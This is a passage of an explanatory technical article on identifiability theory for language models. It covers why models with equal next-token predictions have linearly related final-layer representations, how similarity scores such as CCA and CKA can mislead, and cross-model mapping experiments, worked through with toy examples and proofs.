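# Identifiability theory and linear maps between model representations

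## Linear maps between models, and what identifiability means

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers at each layer and predicts the next word from the last list. Two separately trained models produce different numbers for the same sentence, but researchers often find that multiplying the first model's numbers by a matrix, the same one for every sentence, approximates the second's. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, is the study of which differences between two models cannot affect their predictions. It matters to interpretability researchers, who look inside a model for numbers that track a concept such as truth or sentiment and want to know whether a finding in one model holds in another.

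### A language model with two numbers

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is first turned into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector in the stream at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the text so far, also called an embedding, activation or hidden state. We write f(x) for the representation of a text x at the last layer before the output.

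*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model predicts the next token from f(x). The model also has a vector g(y), the *unembedding*, for every token y that could come next. Multiplying f(x) and g(y) entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for y, the *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

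Consider a toy model whose representations have two numbers, whereas those of real models have hundreds or thousands. Its vocabulary has three tokens, and its representation of the text "The capital of France is" is f = (1, 2).

| Token | Unembedding g | Logit f·g | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 1) | 5 | 84.4% |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 3 | 11.4% |
| cheese | (0, 1) | 2 | 4.2% |

Much interpretability work consists of finding useful vectors in this space. A *probe* is a linear function that predicts a property from a representation, for instance by taking a weighted sum of its entries. A *steering direction* is a vector that researchers add to the representation to change the model's behavior. In the toy model, adding (1, 0) to f raises the probability of "Paris" from 84% to 98%. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each representation as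 a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction stands for one concept.

### Fitting a map and scoring it

To compare two models, a researcher runs both on the same n texts and records each model's representation of every text as a vector. The first model's vectors form the rows of a table X, and the second's form the rows of a table Y. The researcher then looks for a matrix A and an offset b that bring XA + b close to Y. (The offset makes the map affine, but researchers mostly call it linear.) If the two models' representations have different lengths, A is not square.

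There are three common ways to choose A. *Least squares* picks the A and b with the smallest total squared error. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on the squared entries of A, which keeps the weights from growing very large to fit noise when there are many dimensions and few texts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted ridge maps between eleven language models, using 5,400 ordinary questions in the basic case. *Orthogonal Procrustes* permits only rotations and reflections, so the map cannot stretch or shear anything. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compute it by centring both tables, factoring YᵀX into UΣVᵀ (the singular value decomposition) and dropping Σ, which holds the stretching, to leave UVᵀ.

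The scores all have a maximum of 1 but measure different things. *R²* is the share of the variance in Y that the map accounts for. *Held-out R²* is R² on texts not used to fit the map, and it falls below zero when the map does worse than always guessing the average. *Mean CCA*, from canonical correlation analysis, treats X and Y symmetrically. The procedure finds a weighted sum of X's columns and one of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations, and it equals 1 when the representations are exactly linearly related. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, warn that a network's many noisy, low-variance dimensions can produce high correlations by chance, so they keep only the dimensions with the most variance before applying CCA.

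*CKA*, or centred kernel alignment, compares two models without fitting a map between them. It takes the dot products between each model's representations of every pair of texts, and measures how well the two resulting tables match. For centred X and Y, CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted a score that ignores rotation and overall scale but changes under uneven stretching.

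### Identifiability, strict and weaker

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. The parameters are *identifiable* if different settings always give different distributions. For example, a coin's chance of landing heads is identifiable because coins with different chances land heads at different rates in the long run.

Now suppose that a measurement has an average of a + b, and that a and b are both unknown. The settings (1, 4) and (2, 3) give the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The data do determine the sum, which is 5 here, so any two settings that agree with the data differ only by an amount moved from a to b. Statisticians say that the parameters are identifiable *up to* that shift. In general, a model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if two settings with the same distribution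 can differ only by a transformation in that class. It is safe to report any quantity that every transformation in the class leaves unchanged, such as a + b in this example.

The weights of a neural network do not meet the strict definition of identifiability, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons. The first computes max(0, x) and passes it on with weight 2, and the second computes max(0, −x) and passes it on with weight 3. If we swap the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections, every entry in the list of weights changes, but the output stays the same for every x. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Roeder and colleagues use this swap to explain why deep networks cannot be strictly identifiable. They instead consider the functions f and g that the weights compute, and require each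 to be identifiable only up to a linear map.

### A change of basis that leaves every output alone

We should expect a linear ambiguity here because the logit is the dot product of f and g. We can build a second toy model by replacing every representation f with A f, where A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], and multiplying every unembedding by the inverse transpose of A, which is [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 1]]. For the France sentence, the representation changes from (1, 2) to (4, 2), and the vector for "Paris" changes from (3, 1) to (1.5, −0.5). The logit for "Paris" is 4 × 1.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = 5, as before. The logits for "Lyon" and "cheese" also stay the same, at 3 and 2.

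This works for any invertible A, any text and any token, because the inverse transpose cancels A inside the dot product. No number of outputs is enough to tell the two models apart. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in describing the softmax, adding one fixed vector to all the unembeddings also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every logit for a given text by the same amount. The theory therefore deals with differences between unembeddings.

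In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) write the resulting relation between two models, called *linear equivalence*, as f = A f′, with the inverse transpose of A relating the unembedding differences.

The geometry inside the two toy models differs, though. If another text has the representation (2, −1), it is at a right angle to (1, 2) in the first model. In the second model these vectors become (3, −1) and (4, 2), and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Similarity scores can also disagree about the two models. For four texts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), mean CCA between the original representations and those produced by applying A is 1, while CKA is only 0.80.

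Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation version of this on a trained transformer by multiplying a random rotation into every matrix that connects to the residual stream. The loss, about 3.02 before the change, rose by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. But they also found that trained models do not use their axes at random. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 with extreme values. They mainly suspected the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training. So in practice, training can determine some properties of a representation that the model's outputs do not.

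The choice of score depends partly on this point. Nielsen and colleagues start from the predictions, and argue that a similarity measure should ignore any transformation that leaves the output distribution unchanged, which favours CCA. Kornblith and colleagues start from training. They argue that a score that ignores stretching loses real information, because gradient descent is sensitive to stretching and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar high-variance directions. Both arguments seem right for the questions they address. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that a claim about representations is incomplete until its author states which transformations count as leaving the representation the same. The more transformations an author allows, the fewer properties are preserved. Any invertible linear map preserves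 subspaces and their dimensions, but preserving angles requires a rotation with at most a uniform rescaling, and preserving lengths requires a rotation alone.

### Three ways to get a good fit

A linear map between two models may fit well because the models make the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two models of the softmax type have the same output distribution, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their last-layer representations must be linearly related. A good fit between those layers would then follow from the models' agreement about the next token and provide little further information. The result is narrow because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the softmax formula describes only the layer just before the output, whereas many of the maps that interpretability researchers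 fit connect middle layers.

A more ambitious reading is that both models recovered the variables that generated the data. This is a separate claim from agreement between models, and the title of *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) contains the usual names for the two properties. *Statistical identifiability* means that retraining the same kind of model gives the same representation, up to a stated transformation. *Structural identifiability* means that the representation matches the variables that generated the data, again up to a stated transformation. Two models can agree without having recovered those variables, just as two thermometers with the same manufacturing fault can agree on the wrong temperature.

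A linear map may also fit well only because it has enough adjustable weights. Suppose each representation has 4,096 numbers and the researcher fits the map on 1,000 texts. For each coordinate of the target, the map then has 4,096 weights to match 1,000 values. If the 1,000 source vectors are linearly independent, least squares matches every value exactly, even if the target is random noise. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that when the representations have at least as many dimensions as there are texts, and the texts' vectors are linearly independent, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives every representation the same value. Researchers can detect a map that has only memorised its targets by testing it on held-out texts.

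CKA can also be high for unrelated models. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so two unrelated models can produce matching tables of dot products, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports CKA values approaching 1 between unrelated random representations. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance when there are more comparisons.

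Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend shuffling one model's texts so that the pairing is meaningless, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled results. They applied this check to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Most of the apparent convergence in whole-space scores such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

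Some results easily pass a shuffling test. Murphy and Brostow compared the directions that promote each of 1,456 words in language models from different families, using a version of CKA corrected for the bias. In late layers the score averaged 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the word labels. Chance cannot explain that difference, but we can't tell from it alone whether the agreement is forced or the models share variables.

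These explanations lead to different conclusions for a researcher who wants to carry a finding from one model to another, such as a probe for whether a statement is true. The probe's weights are meaningless when copied directly into another model. In the toy example, a probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 on the first model and 4 on the second, for the same sentence and the same predictions. The researcher therefore needs a map between the two representations. If the map fits only because it is flexible, the carried probe is noise. If the representations really are linearly related, every probe in one model has an exact counterpart in the other, including a bad probe that picked up sentence length instead of truth.

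A relation that holds on the texts used for fitting may fail on the texts where the probe is used. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, check for this by fitting their maps on neutral sentences and then testing probes for truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues found that the choice of fitting texts largely determined how much of a probe or steering direction carried over to the other model.

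## Why equal predictions force linearly related final layers

In the toy example, a change of basis at the last layer left every prediction unchanged. Roeder and colleagues proved something close to the converse. If two models make identical predictions and their vectors are varied enough, their last-layer representations can differ only by a change of basis. The proof needs only a little algebra, and its assumptions determine how much a researcher can conclude from a linear map between final layers.

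### The family of models

The theorem covers every model that computes the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)),

where the sum runs over all the candidate outputs z. The vectors f(x) and g(y) both have M entries. Nothing limits how the model computes them, so f can be a transformer with a hundred layers.

Next-token predictors such as GPT-2 have this form, with the text so far as x and the next token as y. The language model BERT learns by filling in blanked-out tokens, so x is the text with its blanks and y is a missing token. In an ordinary image classifier, y is a class such as "cat", f is the network up to the layer before the scores, and g(y) is the vector of final-layer weights for that class.

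*Contrastive predictive coding* trains a network to recognise which of several candidates belongs with the input. In the image version that Roeder and colleagues used, x is a patch from the top half of a picture and the candidates are patches from the bottom halves of many pictures, only one of which belongs with x. Here g is a second network that turns a patch into a vector, and the candidates change from one example to the next.

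Many classifiers also add a fixed bias to each output's score. The proof still works for them, but the resulting map has a constant offset. The word-embedding method word2vec is outside the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

### The proof

Call the first model's functions f* and g* and the second model's f′ and g′, and suppose that the two models always predict the same probabilities. Take any input x and two outputs a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. Both probabilities have the same denominator, the sum over all candidates, so it cancels. Each model's ratio is then exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)), and the two models' ratios are equal. Taking logarithms gives

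(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b)) · f*(x).

This is one linear equation in the M entries of f′(x). To solve for all of them we need M equations, so we choose M pairs of outputs. We make the second model's M difference vectors the columns of a square matrix L′, and the first model's differences for the same pairs the columns of L*. The M equations together are

L′ᵀ f′(x) = L*ᵀ f*(x).

If L′ is invertible, we can solve for f′(x):

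f′(x) = A f*(x), where A = (L* L′⁻¹)ᵀ.

If L* is also invertible, then so is A, and each representation is a linear function of the other. We built A entirely from unembeddings, so it does not depend on the input x, and the same matrix relates the two representations of every input.

For an example with M = 2, take the two toy models from the previous section and change the vector for "cheese" to (0, 0) in both. (The original vector would break the proof, as we will see.)

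| Token | g* | g′ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| cheese | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first model represents "The capital of France is" as f* = (1, 2). Its logits are 5, 3 and 0, and its probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Suppose we know that the second model predicts the same probabilities, but do not know its representation. The log ratio of "Paris" to "cheese" is 5 and that of "Lyon" to "cheese" is 3, so

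1.5 f′₁ − 0.5 f′₂ = 5
0.5 f′₁ + 0.5 f′₂ = 3.

Adding the equations gives 2 f′₁ = 8, so f′ must be (4, 2). For another text, with f* = (2, −1), the right-hand sides are 5 and 1, so f′ must be (3, −1). In matrix form, L* = [[3, 1], [1, 1]] and L′ = [[1.5, 0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. The formula gives A = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], the matrix we used to build the second model.

A similar argument relates the unembeddings. Roeder and colleagues state that g′(y) = B g*(y) for some invertible matrix B. This is slightly too strong, because the predictions depend only on the differences between unembeddings. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states the result for these differences. Under the condition discussed next, two models make the same predictions exactly when they are linearly equivalent, as defined in the previous section.

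### The diversity condition

With the original vector (0, 1) for "cheese", all three tokens in the first toy model have a 1 in second place, so the differences from "cheese" are (3, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "Lyon". These point in the same direction, so L* has no inverse. The second entry of f adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. A model could therefore store anything there, such as the length of the sentence or the square of the first entry, without changing its predictions. Two models of this kind can make identical predictions even when no linear map connects their representations.

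The *diversity condition* rules this out by requiring M pairs of outputs for which L′ and L* are both invertible. That takes at least M + 1 outputs. For example, three tokens form three pairs, but at most two of the differences are independent, because the "Paris"–"Lyon" difference equals the "Paris"–"cheese" difference minus the "Lyon"–"cheese" difference.

Large vocabularies provide more than enough outputs. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 3,584 numbers in each representation and about 150,000 tokens. Classifiers often have too few outputs. If an image network has 2,048 features and ten classes, its output differences span at most nine dimensions, so its predictions leave at least 2,039 undetermined. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may be restrictive for classifiers with few classes.

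Even with enough tokens, their vectors may not spread out in all directions. Roeder and colleagues argue that training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so the chance that the difference vectors line up exactly is zero. That seems right, but if they nearly line up, small errors in the log ratios can become large errors in the solution. Suppose the second model's two differences are (1, 0) and (1, 0.001). Then f′₂ is 1,000 times the gap between the two log ratios, so an error of 0.01 in one log ratio moves f′₂ by 10. In the published version of their paper, Roeder and colleagues suggest picking other pairs of outputs until the matrix is better conditioned. This helps if the choice of pairs was unlucky, but not if the vectors of the whole vocabulary barely vary in some direction.

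Nielsen and colleagues require only one of the two models to be diverse, provided that its representations also span the whole space. Suppose the first model meets both requirements. Then the values of L*ᵀ f*(x) span the whole space as x varies. L′ᵀ f′(x) equals L*ᵀ f*(x) for every x, so L′ must be invertible too.

In Nielsen and colleagues' result, the two models must have the same set of outputs and the same M, but they can differ in architecture and number of layers. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the diversity condition in *All or None*. Their more general result covers models of unequal dimension, as well as directions that the outputs never use.

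### Forerunners in nonlinear ICA

The proof method comes from *independent component analysis* (ICA), the problem of recovering separate source signals from recordings that mix them, as when several microphones pick up several speakers. The problem was solved decades ago for linear mixing, but when the mixing is nonlinear and the data points are independent draws from one distribution, many different sets of sources could have produced the same recordings.

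Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, got around this by cutting a time series into segments and training a softmax classifier to tell which segment a data point came from. They assumed that the data came from independent sources through a smooth, invertible mixing, and that the sources' variances changed from segment to segment in sufficiently different ways. With unlimited data, the classifier's last hidden layer then matches a fixed function of each source, such as its square, up to an invertible linear map and an offset.

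In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the time segment with any observed side variable, such as a class label or the sound that accompanies a video. Their *Assumption of Variability* is a precursor of the diversity condition. For n sources, it requires 2n + 1 values of the side variable whose effects on the sources differ in 2n linearly independent ways. They call it the only assumption in their main theorem that is neither weak nor natural.

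*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) has the model closest in form. It also scores a pair with the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the theorem requires M + 1 values of y whose differences form an invertible matrix. But it gives the probability of x given y, so the normaliser depends on y and does not cancel when we compare two values of y. The remaining term is the same for every x, so it appears in the result as the constant offset c in f′ = A f* + c.

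Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that real sources generated the data and conclude that the network recovers them, as do Hyvärinen and colleagues. Roeder and colleagues don't make this assumption. Their proof is shorter and applies to the models people use in practice, but it only relates the two models to each other.

### What a forced relation is worth as evidence

The proof does not depend on what the inputs are about, how the models were trained, or any variable in the world. If two diverse models make identical predictions, finding a linear relation between their final layers therefore tells a researcher nothing beyond what the predictions already imply.

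Suppose we invent 1,000 nonsense strings and assign each one random probabilities for 50 possible outputs. We then train two networks, whose representations have 49 numbers, until both reproduce the table of probabilities exactly. Fifty outputs are just enough to satisfy the diversity condition, and random probabilities will almost certainly satisfy it. The two final layers are then exactly linearly related. A map fitted on half of the strings works perfectly on the other half, so it passes the usual held-out test even though the table has no underlying structure for the networks to discover.

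Two models that both predict real text well have learned something about text, but the evidence for this is the accuracy of their predictions, and the linear map adds nothing to it. Roeder and colleagues warn of a related danger, that models in this family may learn biased representations that are fixed for a given dataset and task. Retraining on the same dataset and task would then reproduce the bias.

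The absence of a linear relation is more informative. If two models have the same M and the same outputs, but no invertible matrix relates their final layers, then their predictions differ somewhere, neither model meets the diversity condition, or at least one model is outside the family. In practice the predictions always differ a little, and if the unembeddings barely vary in some direction, even a small difference can let the final layers depart far from a linear relation.

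We also can't infer that two models make the same predictions just because a linear map relates their representations. Two models could share the same f but have completely different unembeddings. Their representations would then match exactly, but their predictions would be unrelated.

### How close trained networks came

The theorem assumes exact equality, so Roeder and colleagues ran experiments to see how close to linear the relation is between the representations of networks trained on limited data. They designed the first test to meet every assumption. They drew points in a plane, assigned them to 18 classes by angle, and trained two networks from different random starts to predict the class from a two-dimensional representation. The mean canonical correlation (CCA) between the two networks' representations, which measures their linear similarity, reached its maximum after about 4,000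 training steps.

They then trained contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each network had a representation of 64 numbers and chose among the patches in a batch of 256 images, which gave enough candidates for the diversity condition. Mean CCA between separately trained networks rose with longer training, more data and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, later saw a similar trend in pairs of larger image networks, where the canonical correlations rose during training as the representations of images in each class collapsed towards a single point.

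The largest test used the four published sizes of GPT-2, up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each model, kept between 16 and 768 principal components, and averaged the canonical correlations over all pairs of models. The average approached 1.0 at the last layer. It was lower at the three earlier layers they checked, which the theorem does not cover.

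These results fit the theorem, but GPT-2 was a favourable case because all four models share a tokenizer and came from the same laboratory. Their representations also differ in dimension, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them.

### Reading one language model with another's output head

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, ran a more demanding test than a similarity score, on newer models. They tested whether one model's output head, the final step that turns a representation into token probabilities, could use another model's representations. The *source* model processes the text as usual. An affine map converts the source's final hidden state into the *target* model's space, and the target's unmodified head chooses the next token.

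They fitted each map by ridge regression on 4,000 examples from either MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, or Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they paired each token with the first token in the other model that ended at or after the same character. They tested 34 pairs of models, ranging in size from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

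Gorbett and Jana describe the theorem as guaranteed only when the architectures, training objectives and data match. It actually requires none of these, but it does require identical predictions over the same outputs, and their pairs do not meet that requirement. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have different vocabularies, representations of different lengths, and clearly different scores on the same 100 MMLU questions. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an affine map will work between them. Often one worked quite well anyway:

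| Source model | Output head | Source model alone | Through the other head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-270M | 58% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-270M | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 20% |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that mapping a strong model into a weak model's output head works better than the reverse, and conclude that the source's capacity is a limiting factor. This difference partly follows from the design, because the source does all the computation up to the last layer and a better output head can't supply knowledge that the source lacks. It is fairer to compare each result with the source's own score, and by that standard the loss ranges from nothing to 14 points. The loss is not always small when mapping strong to weak, since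 Llama-3-8B lost nine points when mapped into the output head of a model a thirtieth its size.

Each figure is also uncertain by about five points, because it is based on 100 questions. When the same paper repeats the two maps between Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in its experiment on layers, the figures are 58% and 70% instead of 48% and 68%.

Answering an MMLU question only requires the head to pick the right letter out of four. Free text is harder because every token the combined system writes becomes part of its next input, so errors build up. On 100 Alpaca instructions, two language models used as judges gave the best pairs between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 10, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models using their own heads. Even the successful pairs sometimes broke down, as in an answer about dogs' sense of smell that ended by repeating "highly specialized" over and over. The failed pairs scored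 below 2 and were mostly incoherent.

The best predictor of success was how similarly the two models split text into tokens. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched position by position correlated at 0.90 with the judges' scores. Llama and Qwen, which match on 92.5% of tokens, produced readable text together. Gemma matches the others on less than a quarter of tokens, and every pairing of a Gemma model with a model from another family failed.

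The theorem gives a reason to expect this. Next-token probabilities determine a final-layer representation up to a linear map. If one model's next token is a whole word and the other's is half of that word, the models are predicting different things.

But shared tokens were not enough. Llama-3.2-1B has the same tokenizer as Llama-3-8B but scored only 1.8 through the 8B model's head. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.1 through the head of Qwen2.5-14B, while the reverse map scored 1.9, even though the token overlap is the same in both directions.

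The map also lost accuracy when the fitting texts were unlike the test texts. Gorbett and Jana measured this with embedding models, which convert a text into one vector. They trained a topic classifier on one company's embeddings and fed it mapped embeddings from another company's model. When they fitted the map from OpenAI's embeddings to Google's on news articles, the classifier sorted other news articles with 91.6% accuracy, about the same as without a map. When they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews instead, accuracy fell to 86%. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, accuracy fell from 99% to 54%, and adding 128 DBpedia examples to the fitting texts raised it to 94%.

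Gorbett and Jana interpret these results to mean that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task. The news results support this interpretation better than the DBpedia results. An exact linear relation would hold on any text, so if a fitted map fails on new text, either the relation is only approximate or the texts used to fit the map did not determine it well.

Gorbett and Jana repeated the MMLU test with representations from earlier layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was zero at layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. One block before the end, it was 67% from Qwen to Llama but still zero from Llama to Qwen. They conclude that the compatibility belongs to the output stage and is not evidence of shared reasoning. The theorem makes that a sensible interpretation for the last layer, but the zero accuracies are weak evidence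 for it. The test appears to send each mapped middle-layer vector directly to the target's output head, skipping the layers in between. Even a perfect map would probably fail, because a model's head is not built to decode vectors from its middle layers.

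## Which linear properties every equivalent model must share

Marconato and colleagues extended Roeder and colleagues' theorem to models that differ in dimension or fail the diversity condition. They also worked out which findings about one next-token predictor must hold in every other predictor with the same output distribution. Roughly, a finding must hold if it concerns the part of the representation that affects the predictions.

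### The part of a representation that predictions use

Suppose two models each represent a text with three numbers, and both give "Paris", "Lyon" and "cheese" the vectors (3, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Every difference between these vectors has 0 as its third entry, so the third entry of a representation can't affect any prediction. One model could store the text's sentiment there, from −1 to 1, while the other stores the number of words.

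| Text | First model | Second model | Probability of "Paris" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 5) | 87.6% |
| We had a wonderful weekend in | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 6) | 98.1% |
| We had a miserable weekend in | (2, 1, −1) | (2, 1, 6) | 98.1% |

A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers sentiment perfectly in the first model. In the second model, the two weekend texts have the same representation, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them. A third model could drop the last entry and make the same predictions with two numbers per text.

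Let F be the space that the representations span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Marconato and colleagues define ℳ as the projection of G onto F, and 𝒩 as the projection of F onto G. In the first model, F is the whole three-dimensional space and G is the plane of the first two coordinates, so ℳ and 𝒩 are both that plane.

The overlap of F and G cannot replace ℳ and 𝒩, because it can miss directions that affect the predictions when the two spaces meet at a slant. Suppose every representation is a multiple of (1, 0) and every unembedding difference is a multiple of (1, 1). These lines meet only at zero, but the dot product of (2, 0) and (1, 1) is 2, so the representations still affect the predictions. Here ℳ is the line through (1, 0) and 𝒩 is the line through (1, 1).

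The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the part of f(x) inside ℳ and the part of the unembedding difference inside 𝒩. The two subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's *effective complexity*. It equals

dim(F) − dim(F ∩ G⊥),

where G⊥ contains the vectors at right angles to every unembedding difference. In other words, we count the dimensions that the representations span and subtract those that no output can detect. In the example this gives 3 − 1 = 2.

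### Extended linear equivalence

Write P with a subscript for the projection onto a subspace, and g₀(y) for the difference between the vector of token y and that of a fixed reference token. Two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) are *extended-linearly equivalent* if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices A and B such that

P_ℳ f(x) = A P_ℳ′ f′(x)
P_𝒩 g₀(y) = B P_𝒩′ g₀′(y)

for every text x and token y. A must be an invertible map from ℳ′ to ℳ, and B from 𝒩′ to 𝒩. They must also satisfy AᵀB = P_ℳ′ P_𝒩′, which makes the dot products in the two models agree. The definition places no condition on how the parts of f and f′ outside ℳ and ℳ′ are related. If the models have the same dimension and meet the diversity condition, the projections change nothing, B is the inverse transpose of A, and we are back at ordinary linear equivalence.

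Marconato and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when they are extended-linearly equivalent. As in the previous section's proof, taking log ratios of probabilities gives f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y), and stacking this equation for enough tokens gives Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x). Here L may have no inverse, so they use the *pseudo-inverse*, which undoes a matrix where possible and returns zero elsewhere. This produces the map A between ℳ′ and ℳ, and comparing ranks in both directions shows that the two subspaces have the same dimension. Conversely, the conditions on A and B keep every dot product the same, so the softmax gives the same probabilities.

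Effective complexity is therefore a property of the output distribution, so two models with the same predictions must have the same effective complexity. We could calculate it without looking inside a model, as the rank of a table of log ratios with a row for each text and a column for each token. Suppose a model with 4,096 numbers per representation made exactly the same predictions as one with 3,584. The larger model's effective complexity would be at most 3,584, so its predictions would leave at least 512 dimensions unused.

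### Directions that outputs barely reveal

A trained model is unlikely to have a direction with exactly zero effect on its outputs, but some come close. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines the smallest GPT-2, whose representations have 768 numbers. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix sorts directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The amplification drops sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, which leaves about a dozen with almost no direct effect on the logits. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. They can still affect the prediction indirectly, because the model's final normalisation step divides the whole vector by its size. (The theorem's f(x) is the vector after this step.)

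*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the low-effect subspace accounts for a substantial part of the length of residual stream vectors. Cancedda (2024) called the bottom 5% of directions the *dark space* and found that the vector for the first token of a text lies almost entirely within it. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) explains that this lets the first token serve as an *attention sink*, where attention heads put surplus attention, without distorting the logits.

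The theorem covers any direction that affects predictions, however slightly. If GPT-2's unembedding differences span all 768 dimensions, a second 768-dimensional model with exactly the same predictions must match it in every direction, up to an invertible matrix. But real models never agree exactly, and as with the nearly aligned vectors in the previous section, a small difference in predictions allows a large difference along a low-effect direction. So in practice, the theorem gives researchers little more assurance about such a direction than about the third coordinate in the example. Judging by the title of *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), researchers cannot discard these directions either.

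*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) distinguishes a direction's effect on the logits, which determines what outputs can reveal about it, from its importance to the computation. Benchmarks, red-teaming and any other test based on outputs can therefore miss directions that matter to the computation. This becomes a practical problem when developers feed a model's representation back into it in place of a token, as some reasoning methods do. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that a model with ideal token predictions can still drift in the directions that its unembedding ignores, so good predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee that this feedback will work.

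### All or none

Marconato and colleagues next considered what happens when a question q is added to the end of a text s. For example, s might be "All roads lead to Rome" and q "What is the written language?", with "English" as the likely reply. A model is *relationally linear* for q if adding the question has the same effect on every text's representation as one fixed affine map:

f(s + q) = A_q f(s) + a_q.

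The equation only has to hold inside a chosen subspace Γ, such as the one spanned by the differences between the vectors for "English", "Italian" and other languages. Γ_q denotes the part of the space of f(s) that the map uses to produce the result in Γ.

Under mild conditions, two more familiar properties follow. The first is *linear probing*. If we take the dot product of both sides with g(y), the vector for a possible reply, the left side is the logit of that reply and the right side is a weighted sum of the entries of f(s) plus a constant. A linear probe on the text alone can therefore predict how the model would answer the question. The second is that a *linear subspace* encodes the answer. For example, the direction from "Roma" to "Rome" might track whether the model would reply "English" or "Italian" when asked about the language.

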